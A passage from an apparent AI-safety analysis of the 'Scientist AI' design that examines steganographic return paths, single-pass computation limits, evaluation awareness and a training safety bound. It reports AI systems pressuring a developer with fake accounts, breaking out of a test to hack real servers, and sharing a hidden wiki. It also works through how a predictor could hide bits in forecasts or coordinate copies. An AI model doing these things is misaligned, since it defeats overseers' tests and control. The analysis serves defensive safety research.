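A table of the predictor's past forecasts could also serve as its memory, but only if later queries include the table. The network could not erase an entry, though it could add a newer one that supersedes it.

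### Serial steps in a single pass

A transformer's layers run one after another, but each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. One pass can therefore do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before.

Suppose five people sit in a row and pairs of them swap seats 1,000 times. A person would find the final seating by following the swaps one by one. A faster method is to combine consecutive swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one result is left, which takes ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers if the list is long enough.

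Complexity theorists describe the limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Some gates may check whether most of their inputs are on. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, but the seating puzzle is not if a standard, unproven conjecture is true.

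Earlier researchers had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate tokens add. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

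TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in that many steps or with that much memory, up to a constant factor. In the proof of the left side, the transformer simulates one step of the machine with each token. It looks back through the tokens to find what the machine last wrote in a given place, rather than keeping a separate copy of the machine's memory.

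| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot solve the seating puzzle |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory | Still cannot tell whether a one-way road network connects two towns |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and perhaps some others | Can solve the seating puzzle |
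| About n² | More again | Can solve the road problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

The negative results in the table depend on standard conjectures, like the one about the seating puzzle, and assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results need small changes to the usual architecture and an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest. They show that suitable network weights exist, but not that training would find them.

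The theorems also don't give a number of steps for a particular network, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They do suggest that a few returned answers add little. Merrill and Sabharwal had not identified any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help, and for an input of 1,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about ten. A user who pastes in ten old forecasts probably gives the network much less extra computation than one who pastes in a thousand.

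Later work has supported this view. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer's depth limits the number of serial steps it can perform when it answers immediately, but this number rises to T if it first writes T intermediate tokens. On three tasks that probably require serial work, transformers without intermediate tokens needed very many layers or failed. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

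However, an old forecast extends a hidden calculation only if it encodes part of that calculation's result. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) examined filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer. On some artificial tasks, the dots helped as much as written reasoning because they let the network do more calculations in parallel. But even a very large number of dots leaves a transformer inside TC⁰. The dots are the same whatever the network has calculated, so they cannot pass the result of one step to the next.

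An honest forecast can extend an open calculation in the same way. In the earlier bridge example, if a later query includes the network's estimate of the crack's depth, the two passes together compute more than one could. A return path therefore loosens the limits on memory and computation even for a network that can't do steganography. Steganography lets the network use the path for a hidden purpose.

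Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems cover tokens that a model reads back within one answer, and applying them to separate queries is an inference. Their definition makes it a natural one. If f is the network and x is the question, then

f⁰(x) = x and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means that the new token goes on the end of the text. A fresh copy of the network that receives the question and all the earlier answers would calculate the same thing as a copy that had never stopped. In practice users change the question and leave out some of the answers. The network also has less freedom, because each answer has to look like a sensible forecast.

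### The seating puzzle with and without a return path

The puzzle can stand in for a harmful plan. Suppose a document attached to every query lists the 1,000 swaps, and the network can follow 20 of them in one pass. In each forecast, it can choose among four neighbouring values, such as 0.60 to 0.63, without anyone noticing, so each forecast can hide two bits. Five people can sit in 120 orders, so recording one order takes four forecasts, which allow 256 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 4).

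If every query also includes a table of past forecasts, the network can read the latest recorded order from the last complete group of four forecasts and follow the next 20 swaps. It then encodes a quarter of the new order in its forecast. On the next three queries, it repeats the calculation and records the other quarters, using the number of rows in the table to determine which quarter is due. After 49 groups, or 196 queries, the network has recorded the order after 980 swaps, and on the 197th query it follows the remaining swaps to the end.

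Without the table, every query starts from the original seating and stops at swap 20, so more queries make no further progress. The limits on memory and computation therefore hold, even though the network can encode as well as before. The output limit is still vulnerable, because each forecast can convey two hidden bits to anyone who knows the code. That person could finish the calculation elsewhere, but putting the result into a new query would reopen a return path.

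| Swaps the network can follow in one pass | Query that reaches the end, if old forecasts return | Furthest swap reached, if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 197th | 20 |
| 100 | 37th | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1st | 1,000 |

In the last row, the network does the whole calculation in one pass. It needs neither the code nor the table, so closing the return path does not stop it.

Rounding the old forecasts before they return would slow the network down without stopping it. All the values from 0.60 to 0.63 round to 0.6, so a choice among them would convey nothing. A choice among 0.63 to 0.66 would still convey one bit, because two of the values round to 0.6 and two round to 0.7. If the ranges are evenly distributed, three in ten still allow a choice between two rounded values, and the average forecast conveys 0.3 bits instead of two. The puzzle would then take more than 1,100 queries.

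It would go faster if each forecast came with an explanation containing seven places where either of two expressions would sound equally natural. One answer could then record the whole order, and the 50th query would reach the end.

### Closing the return path

If a network with the skill at encoding (the root cause) would use it, the chance that all three limits fail through an open return path (the coupling factor) is

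P(all three fail) = P(skill) × P(open path, given the skill).

Suppose the first factor is 10% and the second, the chance of an open path, is 20%. The output limit is then exposed with a probability of 10%, and all three limits with a probability of 2%. If designers reduce the chance of an open path to 1%, the probability that all three limits are exposed falls to 0.1%, while the probability for the output limit stays at 10%. Designers can check their progress by tracing where answers go.

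A program could easily find some return paths by searching each query for the network's earlier forecasts, which it could then remove. It would miss forecasts that somebody had reworded or had published on a website that a later query quotes. Nobody can completely close the return path for a language model that writes its answers token by token.

Users' choice of their next question is also a return path. It would be hard to close, but it is much less useful for hidden messages. A user may well ask a different question after a forecast of 80% than after one of 20%, but almost nobody would do so after 61% instead of 62%. To send a message this way, the network would have to distort its forecasts enough to change what users ask, which would reduce its accuracy far more than small distortions would.

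In the July 2026 version of Scientist AI, the truth values drawn for a chain of statements form a return path within a single query. The random draw greatly limits how much information this path can carry. If the Predictor gave a statement a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.60 to send a signal, the drawn value would change only one time in 25. Each draw would convey about 0.001 bits, so passing on one bit would take roughly 800 statements. The wording of the statements could carry much more information, but the Explainer writes them, so the Predictor could not encode anything there directly. The guardrail's history of past queries would also carry more than the draws if it contained the exact forecasts.

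### How well models encode

There is less evidence about this skill than there is theory. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, reports tests of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra from September 2026. The testers told the model to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The results are therefore relevant to a predictor, which would have to encode and decode in a single pass.

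The post's tables give inconsistent results. In one, the model scores 61% on an encoding task and 85% on a decoding task, while in another it scores 75% and 92%. A third table, on the effect of filler tokens, lists decoding at 84.6%, which is consistent with the 85% figure. In either case, the model could often encode and usually decode, but did neither reliably.

A long hidden calculation requires very reliable transfers. If we take the higher scores and assume that encoding and decoding fail independently, the model would pass on a message correctly 69% of the time (0.75 × 0.92). The seating puzzle takes 49 such transfers in a row. If each succeeded 69% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all of them would be about one in 80 million. If each succeeded 99% of the time, the chance would be 61%. A network could raise its chances by repeating each message, but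 this would take more queries. A single short message needs only one successful transfer, so today's models may be reliable enough to pass on a few bits but far too unreliable to continue a long calculation.

Even this comparison probably overstates the predictor's abilities. A general encoding score is weak evidence of whether a network could hide a message in the last digit of a forecast, with about two bits to work with and no instruction to do it. Separate copies would also need to share a code. They have the same weights, so a code learned in training would be available to all of them, but there is no obvious reason for one to develop if training never rewards the network for reading its own messages.

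Models are also getting better at controlling what they write while they work on a problem, which is part of what encoding requires. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models, both common ways of improving models, can increase this control. Recent models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

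### Reasoning without visible steps

A network that can do more in one pass weakens a computation limit without encoding anything. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence about encoding. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that people could learn a lot from a model's written reasoning because the model can't finish some tasks without writing its reasoning out. The number of such tasks depends on how much the model can do without writing, which changed quickly in 2026.

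The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reported in December that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

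*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar figure with a wider range of tasks, including science questions, puzzles and programming. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of eight minutes to an hour.

That estimate depends heavily on an assumption about tasks nobody ran. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the testers could not tell where it would begin to fail. On the 31 sets with short answers, the estimated time horizon was two and a half hours. The testers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take a person between two and 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail every one, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets on which the model was nearly perfect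 gave nine minutes. One reader objected that the assumption needed its own evidence. The testers replied that success on very long tasks was unlikely because the model already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, but they agreed that the missing tasks were a serious limitation.

The figure also describes tasks on which the model fails half the time. At an 80% success rate, the estimate falls to less than two minutes on the same imaginary tasks. Readers disagreed about how much planning such a model could do. One thought even four minutes would be enough for a person to start considering how to escape. Another thought up to an hour would be too short for serious long-term planning if AI companies took competent precautions.

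The time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how many serial steps it takes. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes in following chains of up to ten lookups, in which each result gives the location of the next, yet it solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine sudoku with arithmetic. A mathematics problem may take a student 40 minutes mostly because the student has to find the right idea, and a network that has seen many similar problems may need few steps to find it. Results like these are consistent with the theory about TC⁰ and show how much useful work a network can do within that limit.

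As the theory allows, filler tokens improved the model's performance on competition mathematics. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question raised its score from 77% to about 89%, and continuing to 1,000 brought no further gain. Filler tokens lowered its score on one test of strategy. Limiting the predictor to one pass therefore does not fix the amount of computation it can do. A long attached document could allow more parallel computation even if it contained nothing useful, so designers would also need to limit the length of queries.

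OpenAI's study attributes the growth of unseen reasoning to certain changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, before any later training. The study treats the ability to reason without a chain of thought, and control over the chain of thought, as imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor. It concludes that together they point to models becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. The trade publication The Stack reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra already describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also uses perplexity scores to argue that better prediction consistently brings more ability to reason without writing.

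The link with perplexity is awkward for Scientist AI because its designers train the network to predict accurately. If the same relationship holds for the Predictor, each improvement in its forecasts would probably also increase how much it can work out in one pass. The computation limit would then rule out fewer plans than before, even if the designers had not loosened it and the network had no hidden goal or code.

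A model's architecture can directly change the limit on how much serial computation it does per token. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. A 50-layer network that loops four times has the serial depth of a 200-layer network, and the extra computation need not leave any trace in the text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the number of loops left the length of the written reasoning fairly stable on most tasks, so counting visible tokens would not reveal how much computation the model did.

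Designers can still count layers, loops and input length, which together set a maximum number of serial steps that training cannot raise. In that sense, the computation limit does not depend on the model's capability. But the limit is meant to rule out long plans, and how much planning fits within those steps depends on what the network has learned to do in each one.

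## Models that recognise tests and predict their overseers

A capable network might be able to predict, in a single pass, what its overseers will do. An overseer here is anyone who tests the system, reads its answers or decides whether to keep running it. This skill could weaken several protections at once, and unlike steganography, it would not need old answers to return as inputs. A network that recognised tests could behave well in all of them. It could also have more effect with each permitted bit of output by predicting how its readers would respond, and identical copies of it could follow the same plan without a memory to store it in.

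A model that can recognise tests undermines the evidence that its limits work. Designers rely on this evidence when they decide how many limits to install and when to relax one. Recognising a test does not defeat any limit by itself, since a model restricted to 101 permitted answers still has only those answers when it can tell that an engineer is asking. The model does not need a hidden goal to behave differently under test. If training has taught it that exam-like questions call for extra care, it will do better on exams than in ordinary use.

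### A shared error in every measurement

Suppose three safety constraints each fail one time in ten in ordinary use, independently of each other, and engineers estimate each rate by testing. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and never pushes against a constraint in a test it recognises, the engineers will measure a failure rate of one in a hundred for each constraint. Multiplying these rates gives a one in a million chance that all three fail together, but the true chance is one in a thousand.

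In general, if r is the share of tests that the network recognises and m is a limit's true failure rate, the measured rate is (1 − r)m. For n limits, the estimate of joint failure is too low by a factor of 1/(1 − r)ⁿ. This misleads the designer as badly as when a shared capability makes the limits fail together, as in the earlier covariance formula, although here the limits fail independently and only the measurement errors coincide.

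Extra tests add less assurance when the network can recognise some of them. If 3,000 tests that the network doesn't recognise produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the network always behaves well when it recognises a test, recognised tests add nothing to that confidence.

| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests out of 3,000 | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
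|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

These figures assume that the network is equally likely to recognise a test whether or not it would otherwise have misbehaved in it. If it mostly recognises the tests in which it would have misbehaved, the remaining tests are even weaker evidence.

Engineers can check some properties of a limit without such tests. They can count the permitted outputs, layers and bytes of storage from the design, and the network's behaviour in a test doesn't change the count. But they depend largely on observing the network's behaviour to learn whether training has removed its freedom to choose among plausible forecasts, or whether one pass is too short for a harmful plan.

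### How well models recognise tests

Researchers measure evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from ordinary use, either inside a model or in what it writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did both for six open models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They began with 16 pairs of prompts in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. From these they calculated a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer:

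v = average of [a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)],

where a is the list of activations at the last token of a prompt. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto v gives it a score, and a lower score means that the prompt looks more like a test to the model. A tool of this kind is called a linear probe.

Heidari and colleagues then scored 100 real conversations and 100 prompts from a test of honesty, and repeated this with ten different samples. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is clear but not conclusive, because test prompts also differ from real conversations in style and subject. They checked that random directions did not work as well, but the probe could still be partly detecting style.

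The models almost never mentioned that they might be in a test. Another model graded 3,000 answers from each of the six models on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts that looked most test-like in their internal representations. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction in those representations.

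If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges a similar point on its alignment research blog. For the main case studies in one set of audits, its researchers chose transcripts in which the model did not say it was being evaluated, but they call this "far from enough" to confidently rule out subtler forms of awareness.

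Heidari and colleagues also followed two models through the stages of training. The distinction between tests and conversations was already present after the first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text. Training on example answers sharpened it, and later stages left its direction almost unchanged. This matters for Scientist AI because learning to predict text well may be enough to give a network some ability to recognise tests, before anyone rewards it for pleasing people.

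Researchers disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a power law across four model families, meaning that each doubling in size multiplies the measured awareness by the same factor. Designers could use such a law to forecast how aware their next model will be. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models from three families, with more sizes per family than the 2025 study, and found no universal law. As models within a family grew, awareness sometimes fell and sometimes both rose and fell.

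As models grow, the cues they use to recognise tests may change, as well as how strongly they recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that the small models it covers mostly identify tests by their structure, but the largest of them begin to rely on context. An engineer can remove a tell-tale format, such as a list of options marked A to D, more easily than an implausible situation. Editing the prompts and adjusting the models' activations changed the result in about 71% of 200 cases where recognition had been strong, leaving more than a quarter unchanged.

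### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues showed that the internal signal has some effect on what models write. When they pushed the activations of four models towards the test-like end of the direction, the average awareness grade rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The grade measures how far a model's writing shows awareness of a test, so the experiment does not establish whether the models became more or less safe.

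Anthropic reported that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on the behaviour of its model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news service. The model generally became more compliant with safety expectations. Tests would then somewhat overstate its safety, as the argument about shared errors predicts, though the effect is much weaker than it would be in a network that behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test.

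In 2026 a serious incident led to a dispute about the same question. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had internet access and had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

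Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about why the newer models did better. They may have had better training, or they may have been better at recognising the evaluation. Both explanations predict good results in the test and differ only in what they predict outside it.

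Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in an evaluation too often for the results to be reliable. The evaluator could no longer tell whether the model's behaviour in the tests was representative, even though none of its safety constraints had failed.

### Telling training from use

Scientist AI depends more on training than on testing, so a network that could distinguish training from use would be a more serious problem for it. Training corrects only the errors a network makes during training. A network that could tell the two apart could give the expected answers in training and different ones in use. Training would then seem to have removed both the hidden goals and the freedom to choose outputs, when it had removed neither.

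LawZero, the nonprofit behind Scientist AI, has studied one possible cue that a model could use to tell training from deployment. Engineers sometimes train a network with dropout, which sets a random share of its activations to zero so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. They normally switch dropout off in deployment, where Gaussian noise, which adds small random amounts to the activations, is sometimes present instead. A network that could detect the difference would have a clue that appears nowhere in the prompt.

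In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights. They disturbed the activations for a single sentence and asked a question with two possible answers. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so the results are directly relevant to a predictor with one forward pass.

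When the models had to say which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed, all of them reached about 80% accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most were always right. They could still answer simple questions about the sentences, such as which one was about animals, so they were not just picking the disturbed sentence every time. When the models judged a single undisturbed sentence, none reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models detected dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9%.

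Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, became more accurate on both dropout and noise as the disturbance got stronger. One of them, Qwen3-32B, was strongly biased towards answering "dropout". At the strongest settings it was right 99% of the time for dropout but only 14.5% for noise, an average of about 57%, against 50% for guessing. It did far better when the researchers used the words "masking" and "jitter", identifying noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

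Most models also learned from examples. After seeing up to nine labelled pairs, three averaged more than 75%. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, which suggests that the models already associated each disturbance with its correct name. Their technical reports do not mention training with either disturbance, so the source of this association is unclear.

This is good evidence that a network can detect such a signal, but weak evidence that real networks use one to recognise training. The researchers disturbed only one sentence of the prompt, whereas dropout in training would usually affect the whole input and leave nothing undisturbed for comparison. Many recent models do not use dropout. The study also did not look for any change in behaviour. Fornasiere and colleagues ask whether the ability would be stronger in a model trained with dropout, and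 nobody has yet answered that question.

Designers can probably remove this cue easily by omitting dropout or applying the same disturbance in training and in use. Other cues are harder to equalise. Fornasiere and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions", which means that the tasks look different. Anthropic also reported that at the start of one model's reinforcement learning, the model showed awareness of a grader in most of the long coding exercises.

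Awareness of a grader does not always improve behaviour. In another case that Fornasiere and colleagues cite, agents built on an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and kept hacking into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face while reasoning about how to satisfy the grader. A test can therefore make a system look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. Test results overstate safety only if the system associates tests with good conduct, and developers cannot assume it makes the same association in every kind of test.

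### Choosing where to spend a few bits

The output limit can be less effective against a network that predicts its readers. Suppose a committee funds a project if the predictor gives it at least a 60% chance of success, and honest forecasts are spread evenly over the 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00. Lowering a forecast by 0.01 changes the decision only if the honest value was exactly 0.60. To block those projects without predicting the cut-off, a network would have to lower nearly every forecast. If it could predict the cut-off, it would need to lower only one forecast in 101.

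The network's average squared error would rise by about 0.000001 instead of 0.0001, far too little for anyone to notice by comparing forecasts with events. The network would still comply with the output limit and send at most 6.7 bits per answer, but the limit would protect the committee less because each bit would have more effect.

To do this, the network needs information about who reads the forecast, what the cut-off is and which decision serves its goal. The memory limit makes this harder because a fresh copy cannot learn the cut-off from the committee's responses to earlier forecasts. Keeping the cut-off out of the query also helps, though people tend to choose round numbers. A network that could narrow the cut-off down only to a multiple of 0.05 would have about 20 values to alter instead of one. Removing the cut-off would give better protection. If the committee funded each project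 in proportion to its forecast, changing a forecast by 0.01 would move only 1% of the maximum grant.

### Copies that reach the same conclusion

Agents that can communicate have an obvious way to coordinate. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board and shared memory while they worked on their tasks. An overseer who found the wiki could read it or shut it down.

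Identical copies of one network can coordinate for some purposes without a message board. If two copies receive the same query and process it in the same way, they reach the same conclusion, and each can rely on the other having done so. Despite the memory limit, they might share a policy already fixed in their weights, such as understating a certain kind of risk. They could also share a plan without storing it, because each copy can work it out again from the query.

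But agreement cannot replace memory in every case. If an overseer became suspicious yesterday, today's copy would behave as before unless the query contained some sign of this suspicion.

Dividing up work is also hard for copies that are too much alike. Suppose ten copies receive the same query and a plan requires exactly one of them to give a false answer, because ten identical errors would attract attention. Copies that always respond alike will all lie or all tell the truth. If each could lie at random with a probability of one in ten, exactly one would do so with probability

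10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

The Predictor is not supposed to have even this option, since its output depends only on the query. But if each query included a serial number, the copies could use it to solve the problem, with the one whose number ended in seven telling the lie. Dates, user names and document versions could serve the same purpose. Designers can remove some of these details, but a forecaster usually needs to know the date.

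Copies without a ready-made plan must also repeat the reasoning on every query, in different words each time. If copies had an independent 90% chance of reaching the right conclusion on each query, they would do so on 20 queries in a row only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A tight computation limit strengthens the memory limit here, because a copy has to recalculate anything it cannot remember.

### The cost of modelling people

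A computation limit hinders some kinds of overseer prediction much more than others. Recognising a test takes little computation. Heidari and colleagues' probes detected the signal before the model had written a word, and Manek found that in two model families the signal was clearest in a late layer in small models and an early layer in large ones. If a large network has the information early, it has many layers left in which to use it. But a probe shows where researchers can most easily read a signal, and the network may not use it there or anywhere else.

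Predicting a reader's response takes more computation than recognising a test. Comparing the effects of all 101 answers means predicting 101 reactions instead of one, and a conversation of ten exchanges with two possible answers in each has 1,024 possible courses. If the network also has to consider what the overseer expects it to do, one prediction depends on the result of another, and a single pass has a limited number of layers in which to carry out these steps in sequence. A one-pass limit should therefore hinder long manipulation most, and test recognition or a rule of thumb about round numbers least. The limit is becoming less restrictive as models get better at unseen reasoning.

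The design of Scientist AI makes this resistance weaker than it first appears, because many useful questions require the system to predict people. When a ministry asks whether parliament will renew its contract for the forecasting system, an accurate answer requires a model of the officials who oversee the system, and training would reward the network for building one. Scientist AI's designers expect a hidden agenda to take computation away from accurate prediction, but here it would need extra computation only for the last step, choosing an answer that exploits that model.

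### A judgement that rests on limited capability

Developers have to make safety judgements despite this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its argument is also a kind of stack, which includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

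A model that became much better at predicting its overseers could undermine all of these claims. That skill would itself be a covert capability, it would make the tests behind the second claim unreliable, and it could help the model anticipate the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

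METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version omits.

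The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

Their reasoning holds for a weak model but not for a strong one. The risk is again c, the chance that a model has the necessary skill, times h, the chance that it would then use that skill. Suppose tests can only narrow h to between 1% and 50%.

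| Probability that the model is able (c) | Risk if h is 1% | Risk if h is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 40% |

In the first row, the risk is at most 0.5% even under the worst guess about h, so nobody needs good evidence about the model's disposition. In the last row, the risk depends almost entirely on h, and the evidence about h comes largely from tests that a more capable model is more likely to recognise. Greater capability therefore removes the low limit on risk and also weakens the evidence about h that would have to replace it as the main reason for confidence.

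The two kinds of reason can also be harder to separate than the formula suggests. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model is unable to undermine the alignment assessment, and the first heading under that claim is the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The evidence about the model's disposition therefore depends partly on its limited capability.

A judgement of this kind should therefore lapse when capability passes a stated level. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the report's conclusion also covered future models within a specified scope. Such a scope is useful only if developers can tell when a model has left it, and they may find out late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on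 much more non-public data to examine a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, nearly four months before the review appeared.

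## The 2026 safety bound for Scientist AI

Tests are weak evidence about a model that can recognise them. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues proved an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Their proof is short and does not depend on observing the finished network. The bound is the product of two quantities that nobody can yet calculate, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. That argument is much weaker if one feature inside the network could cause all the errors.

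### What makes a Predictor dangerous

The designers first choose a harmful event H, for example that the system has made it much harder for people to inspect it or shut it down. They then compare two ways of running the system for its whole deployment. In one, the Predictor answers questions and the guardrail withholds any answer that looks too risky. In the other, the system never answers anything. The residual risk of a Predictor Q is the increase in the log-odds of H from answering:

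a(Q) = log-odds of H with guarded answers − log-odds of H with no answers,

or zero if the difference is negative. Q is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds a threshold, A_safe, that the designers set. Suppose H has a chance of one in 10,000 if the system stays silent, and A_safe is 0.7, which allows the risk to double. A Predictor that raises the chance to 1.5 in 10,000 is acceptable, and one that raises it to five in 10,000 is dangerous. Motive plays no part in the definition, so a network with an innocent blind spot is as dangerous as a scheming one if it adds as much risk.

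The definition uses the probabilities of the honest posterior, which are the answers Bayes' rule would give from the prior and the training data with unlimited computation. These may differ from the true probabilities. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the honest posterior underestimates it, and a Predictor that makes the same mistake counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases from the theorem, along with misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes and deployments in which several Predictors interact. A gap in the data would therefore cause errors in the Predictor, the guardrail and the honest posterior used to judge them, so the theorem cannot detect this shared cause of failure.

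The honest posterior also has to be safe by its own standard. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but A_safe applies to all of them together. If the guardrail allowed each answer to raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.01, a thousand answers just under that threshold could together raise them by almost 10, which would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that this does not happen, and they suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers. If the honest posterior failed this condition, the most accurate Predictors would be dangerous too, and the bound would be useless.

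### The theorem and its proof

The training objective gives each Predictor a loss, which measures how far its answers are from the honest posterior and is zero only if they match it exactly. Bengio and colleagues divide the range of losses into narrow intervals of equal width, called loss bands. Two Predictors in the same band are about equally accurate overall but may be wrong about different things.

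R_shell describes networks before training, when their weights are random. In each band, some fraction of these networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction. C_bad describes what training does. It is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band, at any step. The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof uses the fact that a trained network always falls in exactly one band. Its chance of being dangerous is therefore an average of the bands' dangerous fractions after training, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band. Each band's dangerous fraction started at no more than R_shell, and training multiplied it by at most C_bad, so every fraction in the average is at most C_bad × R_shell. The average therefore cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell either. The only other condition, a technical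 one, is that training must not reach any set of networks that had zero probability at the start.

The table gives an invented example.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per million | Dangerous after training, per million | Chance that training ends in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
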